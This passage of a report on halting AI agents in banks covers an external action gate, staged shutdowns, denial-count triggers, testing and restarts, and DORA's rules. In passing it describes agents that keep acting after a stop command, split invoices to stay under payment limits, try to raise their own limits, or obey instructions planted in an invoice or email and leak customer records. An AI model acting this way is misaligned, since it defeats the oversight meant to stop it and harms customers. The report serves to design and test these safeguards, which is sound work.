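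The rate is a poor guide to everyday use, because Khan chose the tasks to provoke the fault. On a standard set of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude mostly changed records one step at a time, and neither combined a controlled action with a harmless lookup, so the fault was still there but had little chance to appear. GPT-4o did propose several changes together in nine of its 52 batches containing controlled actions. In a separate test of jobs that needed two changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it proposed both at once in all 500 runs. Some models work one step at a time on some tasks, but a firm can't rely on this as a safeguard.

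### A gate outside both

The third option is a separate program between the agent and the outside world, such as Khan's SoundGate. Before each side effect, the tool sends the gate a request that identifies the run and the action. The gate releases the action, holds it for a decision, or refuses it. It refuses rejected actions, repeats of actions it has already released, and anything from a cancelled run.

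The gate works even if the agent fails to stop, because a tool acts only after receiving a release. If the model continues after a stop command or the framework leaves an old task running, the gate still blocks their requests. The permission check described earlier can serve as the gate if it also records which runs have stopped and which actions it has released.

SoundGate blocked every fault that Khan had found in the six frameworks. In the 1,200 live runs, the number of actions that took effect during an approval pause fell from 215 to zero. The gate also released all 20 legitimate changes in a set of customer-service tasks, adding about 1.1 milliseconds to each, which would be a trivial delay for a payment. These are the developer's own tests, and 20 changes are too few to show how often the gate might block legitimate work.

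This works only if every side effect passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool can act without permission and nobody will notice. Khan prevents this by configuring the operating system so that the tools can reach only the gate over the network. A forgotten tool then produces an error instead of an unauthorised payment. Tools that act by writing to shared files need a separate restriction.

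The gate also can't recall an action it has released. A card payment, for example, often has two stages, an authorisation that reserves the money and a capture that collects it. If the halt fires between them, the gate can block the capture, but the customer's money stays reserved until someone cancels the authorisation or it expires.

If the gate fails, the tools must stop acting, so an outage stops every agent that depends on it. That is the right choice for payments, but it makes the gate a critical system. Khan's version can save its decisions to disk, and it still refused repeated actions after a forced restart.

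### Stopping at once or in stages

Perez compares stopping an AI agent with stopping other machines. Anyone can stop an escalator by pressing a button, but operators shut down a chemical plant in a set order because an abrupt stop can cause the leak it was meant to prevent. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a way to "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez notes that it does not define what counts as safe. Of the 40 AI laws, policies and other instruments Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies what to preserve or when to resume.

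For a payment agent, a reasonable safe state is one in which no new payments can start and the bank has a complete list of the unfinished ones. The bank can block new payments immediately, then take the time it needs to compile the list carefully.

A firm does have to choose when the evidence of a fault is weak. It can then restrict the agent in stages:

| Stage | Payment agent | Account agent |
|---|---|---|
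| Reduced limits | Pays only established suppliers, up to €5,000 each | Issues refunds of up to €10 |
| Read-only | Matches invoices but pays none | Answers questions about balances |
| Full halt | Does nothing | Does nothing |

The account agent can still do much of its useful work in read-only mode, but the payment agent can do little. Reduced limits are a more useful middle stage for payments.

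In the CUSUM example from the previous section, the average fault lasted 96 calls and cost the bank about €14,400. If the bank reduces the agent's limits at half the halting score, after about 48 calls, and this cuts the average loss per call from €150 to €15, the fault costs about €7,900. The lower score also triggers more false alarms, which restrict a healthy agent but don't stop it. The guaranteed average interval between false alarms falls from a million calls to a thousand.

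Lower limits can also cause a healthy agent's ordinary payments to be refused as too large, and those denials could raise its score enough to trigger a full halt. The software should leave denials caused only by the temporary limit out of the score. It should still add up payments by invoice to catch any that the agent splits to stay under the limit.

Stages help most with problems that develop gradually. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor detected about 95% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. With that much warning, a firm can restrict the agent before deciding whether to stop it. Stages are much less suitable when an agent tries to change its own permissions or loses money as fast as Knight Capital's router did. The firm should then go straight to a full halt, because waiting is likely to do more harm than a false alarm.

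## Testing the switch and restarting the agent

A kill switch may go unused for months while the systems around it change. Even regular use doesn't prove that it will work next time. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for websites, caused an outage with a kill switch that had helped them in several earlier incidents.

Cloudflare had an outage of about 25 minutes after its engineers used a kill switch to turn off some test rules (Cloudflare, 2025). The outage hit customers who account for about 28% of the company's web traffic. The engineers followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used the switch on this type of rule, which runs a second set of rules. The switch skipped the rule as intended, but another part of the software then tried to read the rule's missing results and failed because of a bug that had gone unnoticed for years.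 Similarly, a bank that has tested its switch only on single payments can't assume it will work on a batch.

### How an unused switch fails

The recovery program that cancels queued payments has its own credentials, and nobody may notice that they have expired until a halt. Staff can lose access too. Cloudflare's engineers reach their systems through the company's own security products, so a network outage can lock them out of the tools they need to repair it. Cloudflare later reported that only a handful of people had emergency access. It has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026.

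Developers also add new tools, and a halt at the gate won't stop a tool that connects directly to the payment system. A test run before the tool was added would not reveal this gap.

Staff may not know when to press the button or that they are allowed to, as at Knight Capital. The HKMA's *Sound risk management practices for algorithmic trading* (2020), guidance from Hong Kong's banking supervisor, reports that the more advanced banks avoid this by telling staff in detail when to use a manual switch and by giving a control function outside the trading desk the system access to use it. Without such rules, an employee who fears blame for stopping the bank's payments will probably look for a manager first, while the agent keeps making payments.

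### A test programme

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2018), in its guidance on algorithmic trading, expects firms to assess their kill switches periodically, including how fast the switches work. It expects a competent team that did not develop the code to do the testing, and firms to record material differences between the test and live environments. The guidance leaves the choice of tests to the firm.

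The easiest way to test a payment agent's trigger is to replay the logs of past faults through it and see when it would have fired. In its review of trading firms, the FCA found that some chose periods of market stress for their simulations and quickly added new ones as they occurred. A bank could keep the log of every incident and rerun them all whenever it changes a threshold. However, replaying logs can't show how the agent would have reacted to a denial it never received, or whether the halt would have worked.

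Next, staff can run a copy of the agent against a simulated payment system and make the permission check refuse 10% of the copy's calls at random. The CUSUM trigger from the earlier example should stop the copy within 200 calls in about 19 runs out of 20. If four or more of 20 runs last longer than 200 calls, something is probably wrong, because that would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

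Staff can also use the copy for tests that would be too risky on the live system, such as cutting the agent's connection to the kill switch or stopping the agent halfway through a batch. If they plant a known number of half-finished payments, they can check that the recovery program finds them all.

The copy may lack the one forgotten connection that matters, so the bank also needs to halt the live agent, at a quiet hour and with the fallback ready. To set off the trigger, staff can put ten made-up invoices in the queue, all above the payment limit. The payee should be an account that the bank owns, in case the agent splits an invoice and pays it. Six denials in a row will halt the agent. Staff then use its credentials to try every known route to the payment system, and each attempt should fail. The results might look like this:

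| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:00:00 | The check refuses the first made-up invoice |
| 03:00:30 | The sixth denial sets off the trigger |
| 03:00:32 | The check starts refusing everything |
| 03:00:41 | The last payment leaves the queue |
| 03:04:00 | The employee on duty confirms the alert |

The most important measurement is the time from the first fault to the last side effect, which is 41 seconds here. Staff should take the time of the last side effect from the payment system's log, because the agent's log may omit payments that were still in the queue. Detection took 30 of the 41 seconds. The nine seconds after the check closed are more worrying because the block on the queue was slow. On a busy day, a queue that releases two payments a second would send 18 more in that time.

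The test should also cover what happens after the halt. The HKMA expects banks to have real-time alerts for abnormal activity, such as trading that continues after someone has used the kill switch. It also expects them to test their fallbacks regularly, so that staff know how to use them. Keeping the agent off for an hour while staff process real invoices by hand would test the fallback.

The HKMA asks for a review of algorithms and controls at least once a year. That is probably not often enough for an agent whose tools and credentials change every month. A bank could repeat the tests on the copy after each change and halt the live agent once a quarter.

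### Deciding to restart

After a real halt, unpaid invoices pile up and the pressure to restart grows. The PRA expects the kill-switch procedure to state who may restart trading and which factors they should consider, but the PRA doesn't list those factors.

Operators should find the cause of a halt before restarting a payment agent, and their explanation should account for every denial in the log. For example, an outdated supplier list would explain why the check refused payments to new suppliers, but not why the agent tried to raise its own limit the same morning.

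Staff also need to reconcile the books. The bank can restart the agent while the outcome of a few transfers is still unknown, as long as it keeps the invoices for those transfers out of the agent's queue.

People often change settings in a hurry during an incident. They may raise a limit, turn off a check or give a colleague emergency access. Before the restart, staff should compare the current settings with the last approved version and set an end date for any temporary change they keep.

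Someone whose work is piling up while the agent is halted should not authorise the restart. The agent's owner can make the case for restarting, and someone in risk management can decide. Both need deputies in case the agent fails at night.

The restart can begin with a small batch of actions. According to the FCA, trading firms deploying an algorithm send small pilot trades to the live market and examine them closely. A bank could do the same with payments under €5,000, with staff matching each one to its invoice. The batch has to include the kind of action that led to the halt, or it will provide little evidence that the fault is fixed. It also has to be large enough to reveal a fault that affects only some calls. If the fault remains and 10% of calls lead to a denial, the agent has a 12% chance of making 20 calls without one. It takes 29 calls to bring that chance below 5%.

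The bank can make the trigger more sensitive during this period by restarting the CUSUM score at half the threshold instead of zero. Three denials in a row will then halt the agent, rather than six. A healthy agent's score will drift back to zero after about 100 calls on average. If denials are independent, the higher starting score adds at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false halt.

A bank with 500 agents should restart a few of the least important ones first. Cloudflare now releases changes to one of its main systems this way, starting with customers on its free plan, and the software automatically reverses changes that cause errors.

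### Automatic reset or a named person

Stock exchanges offer brokers kill switches, but the steps for resuming trading differ between exchanges. Under its 2020 terms, Nasdaq adds up the value of a broker's trades and, if the broker chooses, its open orders. When the total exceeds the limit the broker has set, Nasdaq disables the broker's connections and cancels its open orders, with a few exceptions. Someone then has to phone Nasdaq's trading desk to have the limit reset.

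HKEX's *Introduction of “Kill Switch” to Hong Kong Securities Markets* (2021) combines automatic and manual resets. After a broker uses the switch, the exchange blocks its orders for the rest of the day and lets the broker resume automatically on the next trading day. The broker can resume sooner only if one of its responsible officers explains in writing what happened and the exchange is satisfied with the explanation. The PRA is stricter and expects a person to intervene before any restart.

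An automatic reset is defensible when the fault lies outside the agent and the software can test for recovery without side effects. If the payment network goes down, for example, software can check it every minute and restart the agent once the network is back and the interrupted transfers have a final status. A software circuit breaker's half-open state is riskier because it tests for recovery with real calls. The bank should also cap automatic resets, perhaps at three a day, because a fault that keeps returning needs investigation.

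If the agent itself may be faulty, a named person should decide whether to restart it. If software restarted the faulty agent in the CUSUM example an hour after each halt, the agent would run about 20 times a day and lose €14,400 each time, or about €300,000 a day.

HKEX's overnight reset is easier to defend than an hourly one because the broker chose to stop and has until the next trading day to fix the problem. But the reset happens automatically, whether or not the broker has fixed anything. If a bank copied this design for a payment agent, the agent could restart the next morning with the same fault.

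### What repeated alarms do to people

Having a named person restart the agent offers little protection if they don't check the log first. Repeated false halts can encourage people to skip that check. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how this kind of habit develops with alarms. Designers set thresholds low to avoid missing anything, most alarms turn out to be false, and people start to respond more slowly or less often.

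Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found mostly negative effects, 14 found positive ones and four were mixed. Some hospitals had disabled alarms because staff could not cope with them. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who missed a sudden drop in a patient's blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm.

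Staff don't treat all alarms alike. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. The median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for the most serious kind and 132 seconds for less serious ones. It took an extra 128 alarms an hour to slow the response to serious alarms by one second, but only about five to slow the response to less serious ones by the same amount. The team could not measure how many alarms were false, so the study can't show that false alarms caused the delays.

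A slow response isn't always a mistake. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) found that in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit, when no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for only 26% of critical alarms. But the most common alarms typically lasted ten seconds or less, and nurses reported checking their handheld devices and considering the infant's history before deciding whether to go.

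Research on drivers is less consistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings whether the system's reliability was high or low. Some earlier driving studies it cites found that more false alarms reduced compliance, while others found little difference.

None of these studies tested halts in a bank. Unlike a hospital alarm, a false halt stops the work until someone acts. Staff can't ignore it, so they are more likely to ask for a higher threshold or to reset the agent without checking, much as Citigroup's trader dismissed the pop-up warnings. To discourage this, a bank can require a written reason for every reset and review false halts each week to correct their causes.

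Each alert also needs someone responsible for it. The Swedish departments had assigned nobody to watch their central monitors, and a physician told Johansson and colleagues that staff sometimes didn't react because they thought the alarm was someone else's problem. A bank can send each alert to one person on duty, then to a deputy if that person doesn't respond within a set time.

Early warnings give staff time to deal with a slow problem before it causes a halt. Nasdaq emails brokers at 50%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 95% of their limit, and the more advanced banks in the HKMA's review set alerts at levels such as 80%. Staff may get used to the early alerts and wait for the next one. Some faults move too fast for warnings to help. At Knight Capital's average pace, the first of Nasdaq's five emails would have gone out about 0.4 seconds before a $2 million limit was reached. The agent should therefore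 stop at the limit whether or not anyone has read the warnings.

### How ready firms are

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of 230 US banking professionals, does not support the June 2026 headline based on it, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026). The headline suggests that most American banks could not stop a faulty AI model.

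Respondents chose one of four areas in answer to the question "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Of these respondents, 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols, 37.83% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, and the rest chose putting things right for customers or preparing for attacks. About a third therefore see kill switches as their bank's weakest area, but the survey doesn't measure how many banks lack one. Respondents had to pick an area even if their bank was well prepared in all four, and those who chose reporting may work at banks with excellent kill switches.

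Wolters Kluwer's press release (2026) encouraged the misreading by stating that the 34.35% of respondents had said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, correctly reported that 72% had named one area or the other. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks, so it benefits if they feel unprepared.

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a survey of 150 UK banking executives in July 2026. It found that 47% had run only one scenario test for the failure of AI-enabled systems and 26% had run none. Even so, 93% believed they could keep the business running through a large-scale AI disruption. KPMG's statement doesn't include the wording of the questions, so a "scenario test" could be anything from a meeting to a live shutdown. KPMG sells advice on managing such risks, and the head of its UK risk advisory business presented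 the findings.

Grant Thornton (2026), which also sells advisory services, surveyed 950 business executives and found that those in banking were the most likely to call their AI controls untested. The three surveys had similar results, but all come from companies that could gain business from those results. None measured how often banks test a kill switch or how quickly it works.

The FCA's review of ten trading firms also gives no figures for kill-switch tests, although the FCA has no such commercial interest. The review found that some firms tested their algorithms without formally documented policies or procedures, which would make it hard for them to prove to a supervisor what they had tested.

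## What DORA requires of a halting mechanism

DORA requires financial firms in the EU to notice faults in their systems promptly, limit the damage and keep important services running. It doesn't mention kill switches, so a firm has to work out from these general duties whether it needs one and how automatic it should be.

DORA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), binds 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks, payment institutions, investment firms, insurers and crypto-asset service providers. Its preamble gives the number of financial firms in the EU as about 22,000. Its rules on risk management, incidents, testing and suppliers contain no reference to AI, software agents or kill switches.

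Some firms, such as small investment firms with few links to others, follow a shorter list of duties in Article 16. That list still includes continuous monitoring, prompt detection of anomalies, continuity plans and regular testing, so every firm under DORA has to be able to notice a faulty agent.

### How an agent comes under DORA

DORA defines an information and communication technology (ICT) asset as software or hardware in the systems a firm uses. The payment agent, the account agent and a trading algorithm with fixed rules all fit this definition, so the duties apply whether or not an agent uses a language model.

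Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, takes the same view of AI. In its guidance on ICT risks from AI, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), BaFin treats the model itself as an ICT asset and expects firms to manage AI systems within the same risk framework as their other software. The guidance is expressly non-binding, but the law firm Jones Day concludes in *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) that firms "must" fully embed AI systems in their ICT governance, testing and supplier controls. That wording is fair because DORA already imposes these duties for any software a firm uses.

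BaFin's guidance is less helpful on agents. It leaves aside how autonomous an AI system is, and its case study is an assistant that helps staff write texts, emails and presentations. It mentions that insurers use AI to help pay small claims automatically, but does not discuss how to stop such a system while it is running.

The duties become stricter when an agent supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would materially harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. At a bank, sending customers' payments would almost certainly qualify, but changing addresses and issuing €90 refunds might not. The firm classifies its own functions and must review the classification at least once a year.

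Many of the details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which supplements DORA much as RTS 6 supplements MiFID II. Together, the two laws set these duties:

| Duty | Any agent | Agent supporting a critical or important function |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the system | As the firm's risk-based programme provides | At least once a year |
| Tools that raise alerts about unusual behaviour | Where the firm judges them necessary | Always |
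| Reviewing access rights | At least once a year | At least every six months |
| Testing continuity and recovery plans | At least once a year | Also after any substantive change to the system |
| Supplier contracts | Basic terms | Also performance targets, audit rights and exit arrangements |

### Cutting an agent off

Article 9 requires firms to continuously monitor and control the functioning of their systems and to limit access to what approved activities need. An agent's permission check enforces that limit. The article also contains the two provisions in DORA closest to a kill switch, one optional and one compulsory.

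Under the optional provision, a firm's methods for managing its network "may include implementing automated mechanisms to isolate affected information assets" during a cyber-attack. An information asset is a collection of information worth protecting, such as a customer database. The provision would not cover a payment agent stuck in a loop, because the agent is software rather than an information asset and nobody has attacked it. An agent that follows instructions planted in an invoice is a closer fit, because DORA's definition of a cyber-attack includes attempts to make unauthorised use of an asset.

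DORA requires firms to design their network connections so that they can be cut or segmented instantly to stop a problem from spreading. Either a person or a program may do this. A bank should give the payment agent its own network segment, because cutting a shared one could also disconnect customer service. As in any halt, the bank still needs to block the payment queue separately.

The European Commission's delegated regulation also requires more precise ways to cut off an agent. Firms must have a process for temporarily deactivating accounts and be able to identify each system that accesses their information. If 500 agents share one account, deactivating it to stop one faulty agent also stops the other 499.

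### Detecting the fault

Article 10 requires mechanisms that promptly detect anomalous activity. Firms must define alert thresholds and the criteria that start their incident response, and must automatically alert the staff responsible. The article requires automation only for the alert, so a trigger that messages an employee without stopping the agent can satisfy it.

The delegated regulation lists what firms must consider when deciding whether to start their response:

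- signs of malicious activity or a compromised system
- data losses
- harm to transactions or operations
- unavailable systems or networks

The preamble states that the list is not exhaustive, so a firm can add a run of denials to it. That would often start the response earlier, since denials can appear before any transaction has gone wrong. Firms must also prioritise alerts so that staff can deal with incidents in time, during and outside working hours. A firm whose agent pays invoices overnight therefore needs someone available to respond overnight.

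For every anomaly they detect, firms must record when it occurred, when they detected it and what type it was. The difference between the two times is the detection delay, so firms can also use these records to judge how well a threshold works. Firms must also synchronise their systems' clocks, because otherwise the measured delay could be meaningless.

The firm's tools must include an automated rule that raises an alert when something affects the completeness or integrity of its logs or other data sources. If the payment agent's log stops recording, a denial counter will stay at zero however badly the agent behaves, so the firm needs an alert for missing data as well as for denials.

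### Containing it and recovering

Article 11 requires firms to activate plans without delay to contain an incident and prevent further damage. It also requires them to keep critical or important functions running and to prioritise resuming work. These duties conflict when a bank halts an agent that handles all its payments, so the continuity plan has to include a fallback.

The European Commission's delegated regulation requires recovery plans to state when the firm will activate and deactivate them. Firms must also plan for the quality of a critical function falling to an unacceptable level. An example would be an agent that still makes payments but sends them to the wrong companies, which a check for outages would miss.

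When recovering from an ICT-related incident, firms must carry out the checks needed to protect data integrity, including any necessary reconciliations. Matching debits, transfers and invoices before restarting the payment agent can therefore be a legal duty.

Article 17 requires firms to have early warning indicators, record all ICT-related incidents, including those too small to report, and find and address the root causes. A rising denial rate is a natural early warning indicator. A single denial will not usually be an incident, because the blocked action did no harm. DORA's classification rules determine whether a halt is an incident and whether the firm must report it.

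### Testing the mechanism

Articles 24 and 25 require a testing programme carried out by people independent of the system, who can be the firm's own staff if it avoids conflicts of interest. Article 25 gives examples of suitable tests, including scenario-based and end-to-end tests, but does not specifically require firms to test a kill switch. Article 10 requires regular tests of detection mechanisms, which would include the trigger. Testing only whether the trigger sends an alert would not show whether the halt works. A firm that relies on the halt to contain incidents should include it in the yearly test of its recovery plan.

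The delegated regulation restricts testing on live systems, which its preamble describes as exceptional. Firms must give reasons for each test, limit how long it lasts and obtain approval from the relevant function. Halting the live payment agent once a quarter, as suggested earlier, would probably need this approval every time. The firm can give the limits of testing on a copy as its reason. DORA itself requires firms chosen by their supervisors to run simulated attacks on live systems at least every three years.

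### Defending a denial threshold

Neither DORA nor the delegated regulation sets values for alert thresholds or requires firms to count denials. BaFin calls thresholds and indicators of malfunction advantageous for AI systems that support critical or important functions, and recommends checking regularly that they work. Article 10 is stricter, requiring thresholds in a firm's detection mechanisms, though not for each AI system. A firm can choose another signal for its agents, but it must explain why that signal would reveal a fault promptly.

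The firm can base its explanation on its risk tolerance. Article 6 requires each firm to set a tolerance for ICT risk, which its management body, usually the board, must approve. The firm must then take measures to bring its risks within that tolerance. It must also list the risks that remain and its reasons for accepting them, and review the list at least once a year.

Suppose a bank's board will accept a loss of up to €50,000 from a fault in one payment agent. In the earlier example, the average fault costs €166,500 under the rule of three denials in a row, which exceeds that limit. The CUSUM trigger reduces the average to €14,400, and about 19 in 20 faults end within 200 calls, at a cost of at most €30,000. The bank still needs the separate money caps described earlier, and it must record any remaining risk on the list.

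The change management rules cover changes to software and "security parameters", which probably include a denial threshold. The person who approves a change must be independent of those who request or make it. Firms must test each change and have a way to reverse it. In an emergency they can act first, but must document, reassess and approve the change afterwards. A required review should prevent lapses like the one at Citigroup, where staff left a loosened threshold unreviewed for two years.

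Replacing an agent's model is also a software change. BaFin warns that suppliers sometimes change a model without announcing it, which makes testing difficult. Such a change could also outdate the firm's healthy denial rate without any decision by the firm.

### What a supervisor could ask for

Firms must give supervisors complete and up-to-date information about their ICT risks on request. DORA has no checklist for kill switches, but its duties suggest questions a supervisor could ask and records that would answer them:

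| Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Why did the firm choose this threshold? | Data from shadow running, the expected delay and false halts, and the expected loss compared with the risk tolerance |
| Who approved it? | A change record that names the people who requested and approved it |
| Does it detect faults? | The times of past anomalies and their detection, and the results of replaying old faults |
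| Does the halt work? | The time from the first fault to the last side effect in the latest test, and the correction of any problems found |
| How does the service continue? | The fallback procedure and a record of how long staff ran it during a test |
| What could still go wrong? | The list of accepted risks, with reasons and the date of the last review |

The delegated regulation lets firms decide how long to keep their logs, based partly on why they record each event. A bank that deletes the denial data from shadow running after a month can't show a supervisor the next year how it chose its threshold, so it should keep those data for as long as it uses the threshold.

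*Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that US and European banking regulators are scrutinising AI agents and banks' ability to recover from serious disruptions. On 7 July 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, wrote to their chief executives about attackers who use AI. According to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*, banks had to assess their weaknesses, rank their most important ICT assets and submit action plans by 31 October. The letter concerned attacks on banks rather than faults in their own agents, but a bank that ranks its payment agent among its most important assets should expect supervisors to ask how it would cut the agent off if it were hijacked.

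### Does DORA require an automatic halt?

A firm would probably breach DORA if it had no kill switch of any kind, meaning it could neither cut an agent's connections nor deactivate its account. However, firms can meet these requirements manually, so it remains an open question whether some agents also need an automatic halt.

No article of DORA mentions an automatic halt, but the regulation can be read as requiring one for high-impact agents. Firms must control how their systems function, minimise the impact of ICT risk and prevent further damage once an incident begins. A manual switch will prevent little damage if the agent acts much faster than its operator. BaFin also considers rapid response mechanisms necessary, because manipulated AI systems can cause considerable operational damage in a short time.

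The opposing reading relies on DORA's wording, which makes automatic alerts compulsory but automated isolation optional. This suggests that the legislators considered automation and left firms a choice. They also could have copied the kill functionality and execution throttle from RTS 6 into DORA, but did not. Article 4 requires firms to apply the risk management rules in proportion to their size, risks and activities. A firm might contain a fault by lowering an agent's limits or by holding payments in a queue until staff check them.

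The argument about optional isolation is weaker than it looks, because that provision covers information assets under attack, not malfunctioning agents. The second reading still fits the text better. DORA requires containment and lets the firm choose the method, provided it works as fast as the agent does.

With the €50,000 tolerance, an agent that makes 600 calls an hour and loses €150 on each reaches the limit after about 333 calls, or 33 minutes. If the trigger takes its average of ten minutes to detect the fault, staff have 23 minutes left to stop the agent. At that speed, an alert and a manual switch could be enough, provided someone is always on duty and the bank has tested how quickly they respond.

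An agent that sends two wrong payments a second, averaging €2,000 each, reaches €50,000 in 12.5 seconds. A person alerted to the problem could not stop the agent in that time. The bank could hold each payment for half an hour, unless it has promised instant payments. Without such a delay, or a much lower limit on what the agent can pay, the bank needs an automatic halt to stay within its own risk tolerance under either reading.

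### When suppliers provide the parts

A bank may buy the language model from one company, the platform that runs the agent from another, and the kill switch from a third. DORA defines ICT services broadly enough to cover all three if the companies provide them on an ongoing basis. Under Article 28, the bank remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties even when a supplier is at fault. Before signing each contract, the bank must assess the risks and whether the supplier is suitable, and it must record the contract in a register.

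A bank that runs an open-source library itself may have no supplier to sign a contract with, but the delegated regulation still requires it to analyse and test the code, where feasible, before using it in live systems. Such testing matters for a kill switch because, as Khan found, a framework may keep acting after it reports a run as cancelled.

Article 29 requires firms to consider whether a supplier of services for critical or important functions would be hard to replace, and whether they already rely on it for other such services. Buying the model, the platform and the switch from one company can create both problems. If that company's login system fails, staff may be unable to reach the switch while the agent keeps working with credentials that are still valid. The firm can reduce this risk by running the permission check itself.

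Article 30 sets out what contracts must contain. Several of the terms are useful for halting an agent, although the requests in the right-hand column are only suggestions:

| Required term | What a bank could ask for |
|---|---|
| A description of the service and whether the supplier may subcontract it | The name of the company whose model the agent platform uses |
| Help with incidents, free or at a price agreed in advance | Engineers who can trace an agent's actions at night |
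| Precise performance targets* | A switch that takes effect within two seconds at any hour |
| Notice of developments that could materially affect the service* | A warning before the supplier changes or withdraws a model |
| Access, inspection and audit rights* | Records of every use of the switch |
| A transition period when the contract ends* | Continued use of the old model while the bank sets a threshold for the new one |

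*Compulsory only for services that support critical or important functions.*

The article does not list a right to stop the agent without the supplier's consent. ESMA expects trading firms to be able to do this, and a bank should include the same right in its contracts for non-trading agents. The right to end a contract is not enough, because it does not let the bank stop the agent's payments immediately.

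For services that support critical or important functions, Article 28 requires an exit strategy that lets the firm leave a supplier without disrupting its business. The firm must identify alternatives and test its plans sufficiently. BaFin advises firms to ensure they can export their models, training data and settings, and to keep copies outside the cloud provider's control. That works for a model the firm owns, but a supplier is unlikely to hand over its proprietary model. In that case, the firm needs a second supplier or a manual process. The exit plan should also allow time for shadow running with a replacement model.

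### EU oversight of critical suppliers

The EU also directly oversees suppliers that its three European Supervisory Authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, designate as critical to the financial sector. EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, the EU's official summary, describes a two-step test. A supplier must first meet numerical thresholds. The authorities then consider, among other things, how much its failure would disrupt the financial system and whether firms depend on the same subcontractors.

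The authorities published their first list in November 2025 and must update it every year. It named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. A bank that uses a model through one of these clouds may therefore have a cloud supplier that is under EU oversight and a model developer that is not.

One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each critical supplier. It can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes, including to security and subcontracting. A supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total. Suppliers do not face these penalties for rejecting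 a recommendation.

Under Article 42, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service until the supplier deals with the risks. A bank whose payment agent depends on that service would then have to switch to its fallback, even if the agent was working properly.

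## When a halt must be reported under DORA

Under DORA, firms must report a halt to their supervisor only if it is part of a major incident. A halt can be part of one if it disrupts an important service for long enough or if the fault behind it did serious damage. A bank with a good fallback can often keep an agent switched off for days without having to report anything.

The test for a major incident is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) (the classification regulation), which supplements DORA.

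### What makes an incident major

A major incident must affect a critical service and meet one of two further conditions. The first is that someone gained malicious, unauthorised access to the firm's systems in a way that may cause data losses. The second is that the incident meets at least two of these thresholds:

| Threshold | When an incident meets it |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | It affects more than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, more than 30% of the financial counterparts involved, more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions, or any client or counterpart of special importance to the firm or the market |
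| Duration and downtime | It lasts more than 24 hours, or an ICT service that supports a critical or important function is down for more than 2 hours |
| Geographical spread | It has an impact in two or more Member States |
| Reputation | The media cover it, different clients complain repeatedly, the firm probably can't meet its regulatory requirements, or the firm is likely to lose enough clients to hurt its business |
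| Data losses | It damages the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, and this harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Costs | It costs the firm more than €100,000, or probably will |

Each row counts only once. A halt that delays 15% of a bank's payments and affects 200,000 clients meets one threshold, not two.

The requirement that an incident affect a critical service excludes very little. An incident meets it by affecting either systems that support a critical or important function or a financial service that needs authorisation. Even if a bank does not class refunds as a critical function, halting its account agent may affect a service that needs authorisation.

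The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), an industry group, questioned this part of the test. Its question appears in *Critical Services Affected* (2025), published by the European Banking Authority (EBA), one of the three European Supervisory Authorities. According to Vixio's *EBA Issues Last-Minute DORA Q&As*, AFME feared that relying on a single criterion might "result in almost every incident at a regulated entity being classified as major". The EBA kept the broad reading. AFME's fear seems exaggerated, because an incident must still meet one of the further conditions, but whether an incident is classified as major now depends almost entirely on those conditions.

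The two-hour limit covers only ICT services that support critical or important functions. If the account agent supports no such function, a three-hour halt doesn't meet the duration and downtime threshold, but a halt of more than 24 hours could.

Malicious access can make an incident major without any downtime. Suppose text planted in an email causes the account agent to send one customer's records to a stranger. It is safer to treat this as malicious access, although the bank could argue that the attacker never entered its systems. The agent used its own access on the attacker's behalf, and the classification regulation is meant, according to its preamble, to capture intrusions that may lead to data leaks. If the permission check denied every attempt, the attack probably failed, so staff need to examine the actions the check allowed as well as the denials that triggered the halt.

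### A long halt, a short one and a repeated one

Suppose a bank's payment agent sends transfers for 2 million clients. At 10:00 one Saturday, a run of denials triggers a halt, and the bank has no fallback. The last delayed payment goes out at 12:40, by which time the halt has affected 130,000 clients. That is only 6.5% of the clients, but it exceeds the threshold of 100,000. The downtime of 2 hours 40 minutes also exceeds the two-hour threshold. The incident is major because it meets two thresholds.

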